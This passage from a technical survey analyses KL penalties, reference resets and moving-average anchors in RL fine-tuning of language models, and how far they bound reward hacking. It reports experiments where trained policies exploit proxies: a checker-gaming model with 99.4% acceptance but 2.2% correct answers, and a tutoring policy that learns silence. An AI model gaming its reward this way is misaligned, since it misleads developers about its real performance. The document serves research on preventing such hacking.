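| 2 | 0.809 | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.713 | 0.071 | 0.004 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 0.304 | 0.030 | <0.001 | 0.666 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 4.16 |

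After three rounds, the effective coefficient happens to be almost exactly the best one for this example. After seven, the policy is worse than the untrained reference. The KL from the current reference, which a developer would normally plot, never exceeds about 0.12 nats, while the KL from the original model passes 4 nats. Anyone who resets the reference should keep the original model's log-probabilities and plot the KL from that model too. They should also choose the number of rounds as carefully as $\beta$, because it has the same effect on the final policy.

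Raising the coefficient between rounds, like stopping, can preserve some of the pull toward the original reference. When the coefficient changes between rounds, the reciprocals add: $1/\beta_{\text{eff}} = 1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2 + \dots$ If $\beta$ doubles at every reset, the sum never exceeds $2/\beta_1$, so the policy never moves past the optimum for a coefficient of $\beta_1/2$.

Resets also make training errors permanent. With a fixed reference, the target keeps A ten times as probable as B, and if training pushes the ratio to twenty, the penalty pulls it back toward ten. If the reference is reset while the ratio is twenty, the next target keeps it at twenty.

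### Why developers reset anyway

With a fixed reference, progress eventually stops because the penalty offsets any further gain in reward. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes this in a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, where the KL term could come to dominate the loss even at $\beta = 0.0001$. When validation scores stalled or fell, the developers replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reinitialised the optimiser. The clearest evidence that this helped comes from the first reset, after which falling scores rose again with the same data and settings. But restarting the optimiser may have contributed. Later stages also changed the data, the rewards and the context length, so the model's overall gains (14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles) can't be attributed to the resets alone.

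*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms* updates the reference either after a fixed number of optimiser steps or when a moving average of the per-token KL passes a threshold. It describes this as a practical trust region that avoids holding the model too close to its initial checkpoint. The threshold version limits how far the model moves between resets but not how far it moves in total, and each reset removes the penalty's pull just when it has become strong.

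The timing of a reset also matters, because the reset copies the policy's faults along with its skills. *ARMOR* (2026), a method that stabilises training with samples from an anchor policy, reached higher performance when it reset the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it never reset it. In another test, one run started from a checkpoint at peak performance and another from a checkpoint saved after performance had dropped. Both runs improved, but the one with the better anchor finished markedly higher.

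**Coverage collapse.** Huang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that resets can speed up training. Training with a fixed penalty can finish within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward only if the penalty is weak, with $\beta$ no larger than roughly $\varepsilon$. They construct a problem in which the base model gives a top-scoring response with probability at least 1/6, yet gradient ascent with such a penalty first drives that response's probability down to an exponentially small value. Average reward rises throughout because other good responses gain probability faster. Training then stalls for a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The construction uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can be the cause.

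With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the target close and easy to reach. If every round converged exactly, the shortfall in reward after $n$ rounds would be at most $\beta \log C / n$, where $C$ is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a top-scoring response. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate rounds achieve nearly the same rate if they are accurate enough. They also prove that on most prompts the policy keeps giving top-scoring responses at least half as often as the base model did. For a simplified PPO with resets, the number of gradient steps needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows only as about $1/\varepsilon^3$.

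"Top-scoring" here means scoring highest under the reward used in training. In the running example, the only such response is D, so the theorem would guarantee that training never loses the exploit. The guarantee covers the top-scoring responses as a group, so a rare one can still disappear. The result is a good argument for resets when the reward is reliable, but it offers no protection when the reward is wrong.

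PPO's clipping rule also limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, but Huang and colleagues find that it doesn't replace the KL term. In their analysis, the penalty sets each round's target and makes it easy to reach, while clipping keeps a few samples with very large importance weights from dominating a batch. They suggest tuning the penalty and clipping together, with tighter clipping when the penalty is stronger.

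Some algorithms reset the reference but have no explicit KL term. Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained by fitting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ to each response's reward minus the average reward, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ updated during training. Huang and colleagues show that this loss contains an implicit penalty, $\beta^2$ times the square of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \| \pi)$. The penalty uses the forward KL, but it pulls toward the recent policy, so it too acts as a trust region.

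### A moving-average anchor

Zhang and Ba replace sudden resets with a gradual one. Their reference is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{ema}} + (1-\eta)\, \theta$$

At $\eta = 1$ the reference is fixed, and at $\eta = 0$ it copies the policy at every update. To analyse the scheme, they track the lag $\delta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ema}}$. Close to the reference, the KL is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction of change in the parameters. Along a direction with sensitivity $\lambda$, a learning rate of $\alpha$ and a steady reward gradient $g$ give

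$$\delta_{t+1} = (\eta - \alpha\beta\lambda)\, \delta_t + \alpha g, \qquad \delta_\infty = \frac{\alpha g}{(1-\eta) + \alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

The lag settles only if $\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max} < 1 + \eta$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest sensitivity. When this product is between $\eta$ and $1 + \eta$, the policy repeatedly overshoots before settling, and above $1 + \eta$ the oscillations grow. With $\eta = 0.99$ the limit is 1.99, compared with 2 for a fixed reference, so averaging barely reduces the stable range. The analysis assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step, so the condition is only a rough guide to real settings.

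A constant lag does not mean that the policy has stopped. Substituting $\delta_\infty$ into the update shows that the policy keeps moving at a fraction

$$\frac{1-\eta}{(1-\eta) + \alpha\beta\lambda}$$

of its unpenalised speed. With $\eta = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 0.01$, it moves at half speed. Only at $\eta = 1$ does the fraction fall to zero, which is the point where a fixed anchor stops the policy. A moving average therefore limits the speed of drift but not its extent, and training comes to rest only where the reward gradient disappears. Zhang and Ba recommend $\eta = 0.99$ with an update every ten iterations, which halves the original model's share of the average about every 690 iterations.

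They report that the moving-average anchor raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 52.8%, from 50.3% with ordinary GRPO. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds also rose, so the gain did not come from narrowing the model's range of solutions. Accuracy also rose in their search-engine experiment. They found that full-parameter training collapsed without a small KL penalty. All these tasks base rewards on checkable answers, a setting where drifting from the original model does the least harm.

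### Resets compared with a falling coefficient

In theory, $n$ rounds of resets have the same optimum as a coefficient of $\beta/n$, but Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than lowering $\beta$ when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model both to generate the preferences for training a smaller proxy and to score the results, so they could measure true value directly. One run reset the reference every 200 steps. Another kept the original reference and used $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which gives each round the same theoretical optimum as the resets. Lowering $\beta$ this way still scored higher than keeping it constant.

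A related comparison used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.06 in one run and reference resets at $\beta = 0.3$ in the other, which should give the same optimum after five rounds. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. If both runs had reached that optimum, their gold rewards would be the same, so the difference must come from the path that training took or from a mismatch between the theory and the penalty in the code.

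Ackermann and colleagues favour the path. After each reset the gradient first spiked and then, well after the proxy reward had levelled off, shrank. As it did, the policy became less sensitive to small changes in its parameters and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own outputs. They argue that long rounds find flat regions where the proxy is reliable, and that the new reference then holds the policy near them, whereas a schedule keeps pulling toward the original model. Longer rounds did work better. But their supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, which fits text poorly, and the measurements show that flatness and accuracy rise together, not that one causes the other. (They go on to penalise the size of the gradient directly.)

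The direction of the KL may also have contributed. The experiments put the TRL library's standard KL estimate in the loss. For GRPO this is k3, whose gradient is that of the forward KL. Under forward KL, $n$ rounds at $\beta$ have a different optimum from one round at $\beta/n$. In the running example, two rounds at $\beta = 2$ give a proxy reward of 0.76, a true value of 0.75 and a 0.8% chance of the exploit. A forward KL penalty toward a fixed reference, at the same proxy reward, gives a true value of 0.68 and a 4% chance of the exploit. Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal close to the reference, so splitting forward KL training into short rounds moves it toward the reverse KL path, which favours the exploit less in this example. That would produce the higher gold reward at equal proxy reward seen in the experiment, even if flatness played no role.

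The advantage of resets also varied between tasks and models. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with a tuned $\beta$ for each method.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
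| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Lowering $\beta$ weakens protection against drift, as resetting the reference does, but it is easier to reverse. The original reference stays in the objective, so raising $\beta$ again pulls the policy back toward it. After a reset, raising $\beta$ only holds the policy near the latest snapshot, including any exploit that snapshot has learned.

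### Keeping the original reference as well

A developer who wants small steps and a lasting anchor can use two penalties, one toward a recent policy with coefficient $\beta_{\text{step}}$ and one toward the original reference with coefficient $\beta$. When training comes to rest, the first has no gradient, so the policy must be the ordinary optimum for $\beta$. If both penalties are reverse KL and every round converges, the policy after $n$ rounds is

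$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{c_n r(y)}, \qquad c_n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\beta_{\text{step}}}{\beta + \beta_{\text{step}}}\right)^{n}\right].$$

With $\beta = 1/3$ and $\beta_{\text{step}} = 1$, $c_n$ is 1.73 after three rounds and 2.83 after ten, and it never passes 3. The running example then approaches its best true value, 0.93, and stays there however long training continues. But progress on the proxy levels off again, which resets were meant to prevent.

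Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters and restarts that average from the original model. Each replacement gives up some of the reward gained since the last one to reduce drift, whereas a reference reset allows more drift in order to gain reward.

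## What closeness to the reference guarantees against reward hacking

The argument that a KL penalty protects against reward hacking has four premises:

1. The proxy reward is accurate on the responses that the reference policy usually gives.
2. The reference policy rarely gives hacks, meaning responses with a high proxy reward and a low true value.
3. Any policy with a small KL from the reference also gives them rarely.
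4. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a small KL from the reference.

All four are often roughly true, but a rare hack can become common at a KL that looks small. Below, "KL" means reverse KL unless stated otherwise.

### How much hacking a KL budget allows

Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the reference gives a hack, $h$ the probability that the trained policy gives one, and $K$ the KL between the two policies. Sorting responses into just two groups, hacks and everything else, discards detail and so can't increase the divergence. Therefore

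$$h \log\frac{h}{\epsilon} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-\epsilon} \le K.$$

The largest $h$ that satisfies this inequality is the most hacking that a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats allows. A policy reaches this limit by scaling the probabilities of all hacks up by one factor and those of all other responses down by another, so $K$ and $\epsilon$ alone can't give a tighter bound.

| Reference probability of a hack | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
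|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 69% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

Making a hack a thousand times rarer under the reference policy helps only modestly, because the KL divergence needed to produce it at a given rate grows with the logarithm of its rarity. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million hack stays below 1% requires a KL limit of about 0.08 nats for the whole response. A training dashboard reading of 0.02 nats per token amounts to 10 nats over a 500-token response.

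*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, which says the hack probability can differ from the reference's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is much looser for rare hacks. At 1 nat it allows a change of up to 71 percentage points, and at 2 nats or more it allows any change.

### How far the penalised optimum moves

The reference itself has zero penalty, so the optimum must have an objective at least as high as the reference's average reward. Rearranging gives

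$$K \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

Moya and colleagues prove that the same inequality holds throughout training if training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient. With 0/1 rewards, the gain can't exceed $1-p$, where $p$ is the reference's acceptance rate. At $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the inequality guarantees only that the KL is at most 22.5 nats, which doesn't rule out any amount of hacking in the table. If the reference produces a hack one time in a million, using this bound to guarantee that the hack's probability stays below 1% would take a $\beta$ of about 11. The optimal policy would then raise the acceptance rate only from 10% to 10.9%.

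The actual optimum can be far safer than these worst-case bounds. With 0/1 rewards, hacks make up the same share of accepted responses as they do under the reference, so a hack with a reference probability of one in a million would reach at most one in 100,000 here. This limit does not hold if the hack scores higher than honest answers. Such a hack overtakes them once $\beta$ falls below the rank-swap value.

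If rewards have no upper limit, the inequality gives no fixed cap on $K$. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ran into a practical version of this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible by comparison, and a coefficient large enough to stop that strategy prevented the agent from learning anything. They replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the total KL of each episode.

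### A square-root limit on gains and losses

A KL budget also limits how far the average of any score can move, provided the score has light tails under the reference. Suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its extremes are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The penalised objective never exceeds $\beta \log Z$, and for a sub-Gaussian reward with reference average $\bar r$, that is at most $\bar r + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. So for every policy and every positive $\beta$,

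$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \bar r \le \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \bar r \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound and tightens it when more is known about the trained policy's tails. The bound helps explain the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues observed in RLHF, but an upper bound alone doesn't explain why training should come close to it.

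*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the bound with an exact expression for the optimal policy's gain in expected reward. The optimal policy satisfies $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z$. Averaging this equation under $\pi^*$ and under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then subtracting, shows that the gain is $\beta$ times the sum of the reverse and forward KL. For normally distributed rewards, the two KLs are equal and the gain is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

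The same limit applies to the true value. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses it to bound the improvement in true reward when a system draws several responses and favours those with high scores. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ in the derivation also gives the same limit on losses. At 1 nat, the average true value may rise or fall by up to 1.4 standard deviations, and the bound does not determine which.

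### Catastrophic Goodhart

The square-root bound fails if extreme rewards are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$. The paper proves that if $U$ is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, there are policies with an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like.

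Their construction starts with a high threshold $t$. The new policy raises the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$ and leaves the proportions on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average reward rises by at least about $c$, because a fraction $c/t$ of responses now earns more than $t$. If $\bar F(t)$ is the reference's chance of exceeding $t$, the KL is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

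For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the required KL divergence stays constant. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the required divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. The table compares the two tails for a gain of at least about 10.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail ($t^{-3}$) | KL, exponential tail ($e^{-t}$) |
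|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true value $V$ has light tails, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference as the KL approaches zero. The policy then has a high proxy reward and a low KL, the two numbers a developer can see, but its responses are no better than before. A separate theorem extends the construction to language models. A model's reward depends only on the finished text, and each new token is added to the end of the existing text, so token-by-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over responses.

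The same failure can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also analyse sampling from the reference until a response's proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error $X$ is independent of the true value $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average $V$ of the accepted responses returns to the reference average as the threshold rises, because the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from error.

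**Light-tailed, independent errors.** Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value of the penalised optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero if the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and the proxy $U$ is continuous. The weight $e^{U/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$, so independent errors leave the distribution of $V$ the same as it would be under a perfect proxy. With exponential tails, the optimum exists only when $\beta$ is large enough, so the limit makes sense only for lighter tails, such as normal ones.

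The errors still use up part of the KL. If $V$ and $X$ are normal with equal variances, the policy gains 71% as much true value as it would with a perfect proxy at the same KL.

Independence is a demanding assumption, and weaker ones that sound sufficient are not. In one of their examples, $V$ is a standard normal variable. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true value and has light tails. Even so, selecting ever higher proxy scores cannot push the average of $V$ above 1, because large errors are an easier route to a high score than large true values. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy range selection still favours higher $V$, so the limit is 1.)

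**Distribution of reward scores.** To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's result on random tokens was ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best had a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas the hacks in the theorem gain a lot of reward for little divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the space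 of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out better exploits.

Kwa and colleagues are cautious about how often the catastrophe would occur, because the low-KL policies are only one of many families of high-scoring policies. They think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and KL. They consider the danger greater when developers hold KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then keep raising its score by making its hacks more extreme without making them more frequent. They also doubt that errors are independent of true value. They use this dependence to explain why earlier experiments found that true value eventually falls when training optimises a small reward model hard enough, even though such models seem to have light tails.

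A reader commenting on the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that true value may be about as heavy-tailed as the error, and that if the two are not independent, the outcome could be catastrophic, harmless or even favourable. This seems to be a valid criticism of any general forecast, but the theorem still shows that a high proxy reward combined with a low KL is not evidence of improvement.

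The theorem doesn't apply to bounded rewards, such as the 0/1 rewards in RLVR, but a large finite error can do similar damage. Suppose the reference gives a million ordinary sentences equal probability, and their rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One more sentence, equally likely, has a mistaken reward of 100,000. Keeping that sentence below half of the output requires a $\beta$ above about 7,200. At that strength, the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to 50.1.

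Clipping rewards at 100 fixes the problem. With $\beta = 1$, the average clipped reward is about 99 and the bad sentence appears once in 10,000 samples. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce other errors. If a trading system's profits are clipped, for example, its reward stays the same however far its gains or losses go past the limits.

### Proxy accuracy and chi-squared penalties

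A proxy that is accurate on average under the reference can be wrong almost everywhere under the trained policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under $\pi$ is at most

$$\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

times the root-mean-square error under the reference. The chi-squared divergence is the right measure here because it averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. A policy that raises a one-in-a-million hack to 9.5% can have a KL of 1 nat, but its chi-squared divergence is about 9,000.

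Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a lower bound on true value. They require only that the proxy $r$ and the true value $v$ have a positive correlation $\rho$ under the reference. Write $\Delta r$ and $\Delta v$ for the changes in their averages, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_v$ for their standard deviations under the reference. Then

$$\frac{\Delta v}{\sigma_v} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left[\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\, \chi^2(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right].$$

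To prove this, we split the standardised proxy into $\rho$ times the standardised true value plus an uncorrelated remainder. The remainder has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can move.

In the four-response example, the correlation is 0.992. At the chi-squared optimum where the bad answer C reaches zero probability, the proxy reward is about 1.00 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.82, so the bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.95. The actual value is 0.996. The hacked policy that reverse KL produces at $\beta = 0.1$ has a proxy reward of 1.98 but a divergence of about 950, so the bound guarantees only 0.02, which is also the policy's true value. A developer with a reliable estimate of the correlation can therefore identify the bad policy from its proxy reward and chi-squared divergence. Estimating the correlation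 requires measuring the true value of some of the reference's outputs, and when hacks are very rare, a sample may contain none.

Chi-squared divergence also offers some protection against heavy tails. The gain in average reward can't exceed $\sigma_r\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for any reward distribution with finite variance. For the tail $t^{-3}$ in the earlier table, the construction's chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 at a threshold of 100 to about 100 million at a threshold of a million. The protection can fail if the variance is infinite. For example, with a tail of $t^{-1.5}$, the divergence falls to zero as the threshold rises, as the KL does.

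Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a model that writes one response and stops, this is the same as comparing response distributions, but for an agent that acts many times, small changes in each action can add up to large changes in the states it reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment with a proxy that rewarded saving money on insulin, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's glucose ended far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone can't, in general, guarantee a lower bound on true value.

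The experiments support the change to occupancy measures more strongly than the change to chi-squared. The scores below are median true rewards, where higher is better.

| Penalty | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | Same as actions |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −47.6 | Same as actions |
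| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |

In RLHF, the difference between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs across seeds (0.27). Each entry also uses the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally couldn't observe. Kwa and colleagues note that their heavy-tail result also applies to KL between occupancy measures, so comparing states does not by itself remove that weakness.

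*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty when learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. Its method, χPO, does this by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing the log-ratio $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimum can multiply a response's reference probability by at most roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL alone. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

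Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of χPO with a case where the data can't reveal the reward model's error. A common response has reward 0.5 and half of the reference probability. Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, but the comparisons contain neither, so the learned reward model may swap their rewards. Suppose each rare response has a reference probability of 0.00005 and $\beta$ is 0.05. If the model swaps the rewards, the KL optimum produces the zero-reward response 69% of the time, while the χPO optimum produces it about 0.05% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 0.08 cuts the KL optimum's rate to 5%, so tuning helps in this small case, but they also construct a harder case where no $\beta$ gives KL a guarantee comparable to χPO's.

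In a summarisation experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO and ordinary preference optimisation had similar win rates at the standard setting, 56.5% and 55.8%. After four passes through the data at a tenth of the usual $\beta$, χPO's win rate was 51.6% and ordinary preference optimisation's was 0.5%. The same $\beta$ restrains the policy more in χPO, so the comparison shows that χPO is more robust to a badly chosen $\beta$, not that it produces better summaries with the best one.

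Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic reward, which is another way to handle the reward model's inaccuracy away from the reference. They caution that it depends on a calibrated estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With five reward models, the typical relative error in the estimated variance is about 71%. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, they suggest using a low quantile of the reward instead.

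### Limiting the size of a change but not its direction

A KL penalty contains no information about which high-scoring responses are correct. Moya and colleagues use this fact to prove a limit on every method that relies only on an imperfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts some correct responses and some hacks, and a second standard of correctness swaps the two groups. The samples, rewards, penalties and updates are identical under both standards. An update that reduces hacks under one standard therefore reduces correct responses under the other, so no such method can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses.

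The guarantee has to hold for every standard of correctness compatible with the checker, which is a strong requirement. If a developer knows that hacks are rare under the reference and correct answers are common, the swapped standard is ruled out and the bounds on hack probability apply. Much of the protection that people credit to the penalty therefore comes from prior knowledge about the reference.

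The KL penalty can make a policy worse. Suppose the checker accepts two responses, one right and one wrong, and the policy already favours the right one more than the reference does. Both responses earn the same reward, so the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference and increases the share of wrong answers.

Moya and colleagues also identify two reasons why hacks can come to dominate the accepted responses during training. First, hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may raise the probability of hacks even more, because the model uses the same parameters for correct answers and hacks.

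In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to replace digits according to rules, and a checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. The model started from examples that were 30% correct, 30% hacks (wrong answers that the checker accepted) and 40% rejected. If training had only filtered out the rejected answers, half of the remaining ones would have been correct. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

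Information about correctness changed the outcome. Moya and colleagues audited some accepted answers and added an update that made the hacks they found less likely, after removing any part of the update that would slow the growth in acceptance. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of test answers were correct. The task had one simple, known hack, so audits would probably be less efficient against many different hacks.

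### Whether hacks are rare under the reference

An ordinary reference model often produces flattery and excessive length, which Hahami and colleagues list among the documented forms of reward hacking. For hacks that seem rare, sampling gives only a weak check. Finding none in a million responses shows, with 95% confidence, that the reference model's probability of hacking is below about three in a million. At that probability, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference could still hack in about 10% of its responses.

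A reference model usually imitates people, and developers trust it because they trust those people to avoid certain actions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the reference and still far from the people. Training the imitation makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, and the penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, but together they don't imply that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \text{people})$ is small. If people never take an action and the reference takes it once in a thousand times, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \text{people})$ is infinite for a policy identical to the reference.

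Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which mixes every program that could explain human behaviour, with more weight on shorter ones. In a situation that has never occurred before, the imitator assigns some probability to people starting to do something simple and unusual. For any program that fits the data so far, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the new situation arises and then maximises reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if the addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the second program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. A policy can therefore switch to near-maximal reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $0.69\Delta$ nats. This bound doesn't depend on how long the policy then acts, and more training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new situations keep occurring.

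To look for a similar effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. The Mixtral base language model served as the reference and also wrote the student's lines. The reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, summed over a 256-token episode. With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point, and because silent exchanges used few tokens, many fitted into one episode.

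The policy used most of its KL on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. Even with a 10-nat budget, the policy left many turns empty. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that share of real conversations. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average KL per token was lower.

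The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can incur a KL penalty once to enter a simple pattern that the reference then continues. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. The ideal imitator in the theorem is also impossible to compute.

Replacing KL with another measure does not necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, a common alternative, is worse. When that distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the reference perfectly imitates the trusted people. A chi-squared penalty would discourage the initial switch much more strongly than KL does, since always taking an action with a 1-in-22,000 probability under the reference gives a divergence of about 22,000. But it would still allow any behaviour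 that is likely under the reference in an unfamiliar situation.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, so a KL limit toward it is at least as strict as a limit toward the person. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate one, but they hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models in it might overlook the same possibility.

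## How strong a penalty prevents reward hacking in experiments

In experiments published in 2026, a penalty coefficient of 0.05 stopped reward hacking in one training run, did not stop it in another and lowered accuracy in a third. Researchers have measured the penalty's effect on hacking since 2022, and their results depend heavily on the proxy reward, its scale and the training algorithm.

### A gold model in place of people

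Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of true value. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model labeled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy with PPO and scored its responses with both models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

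Let $d$ be the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy. The gain in gold score during reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

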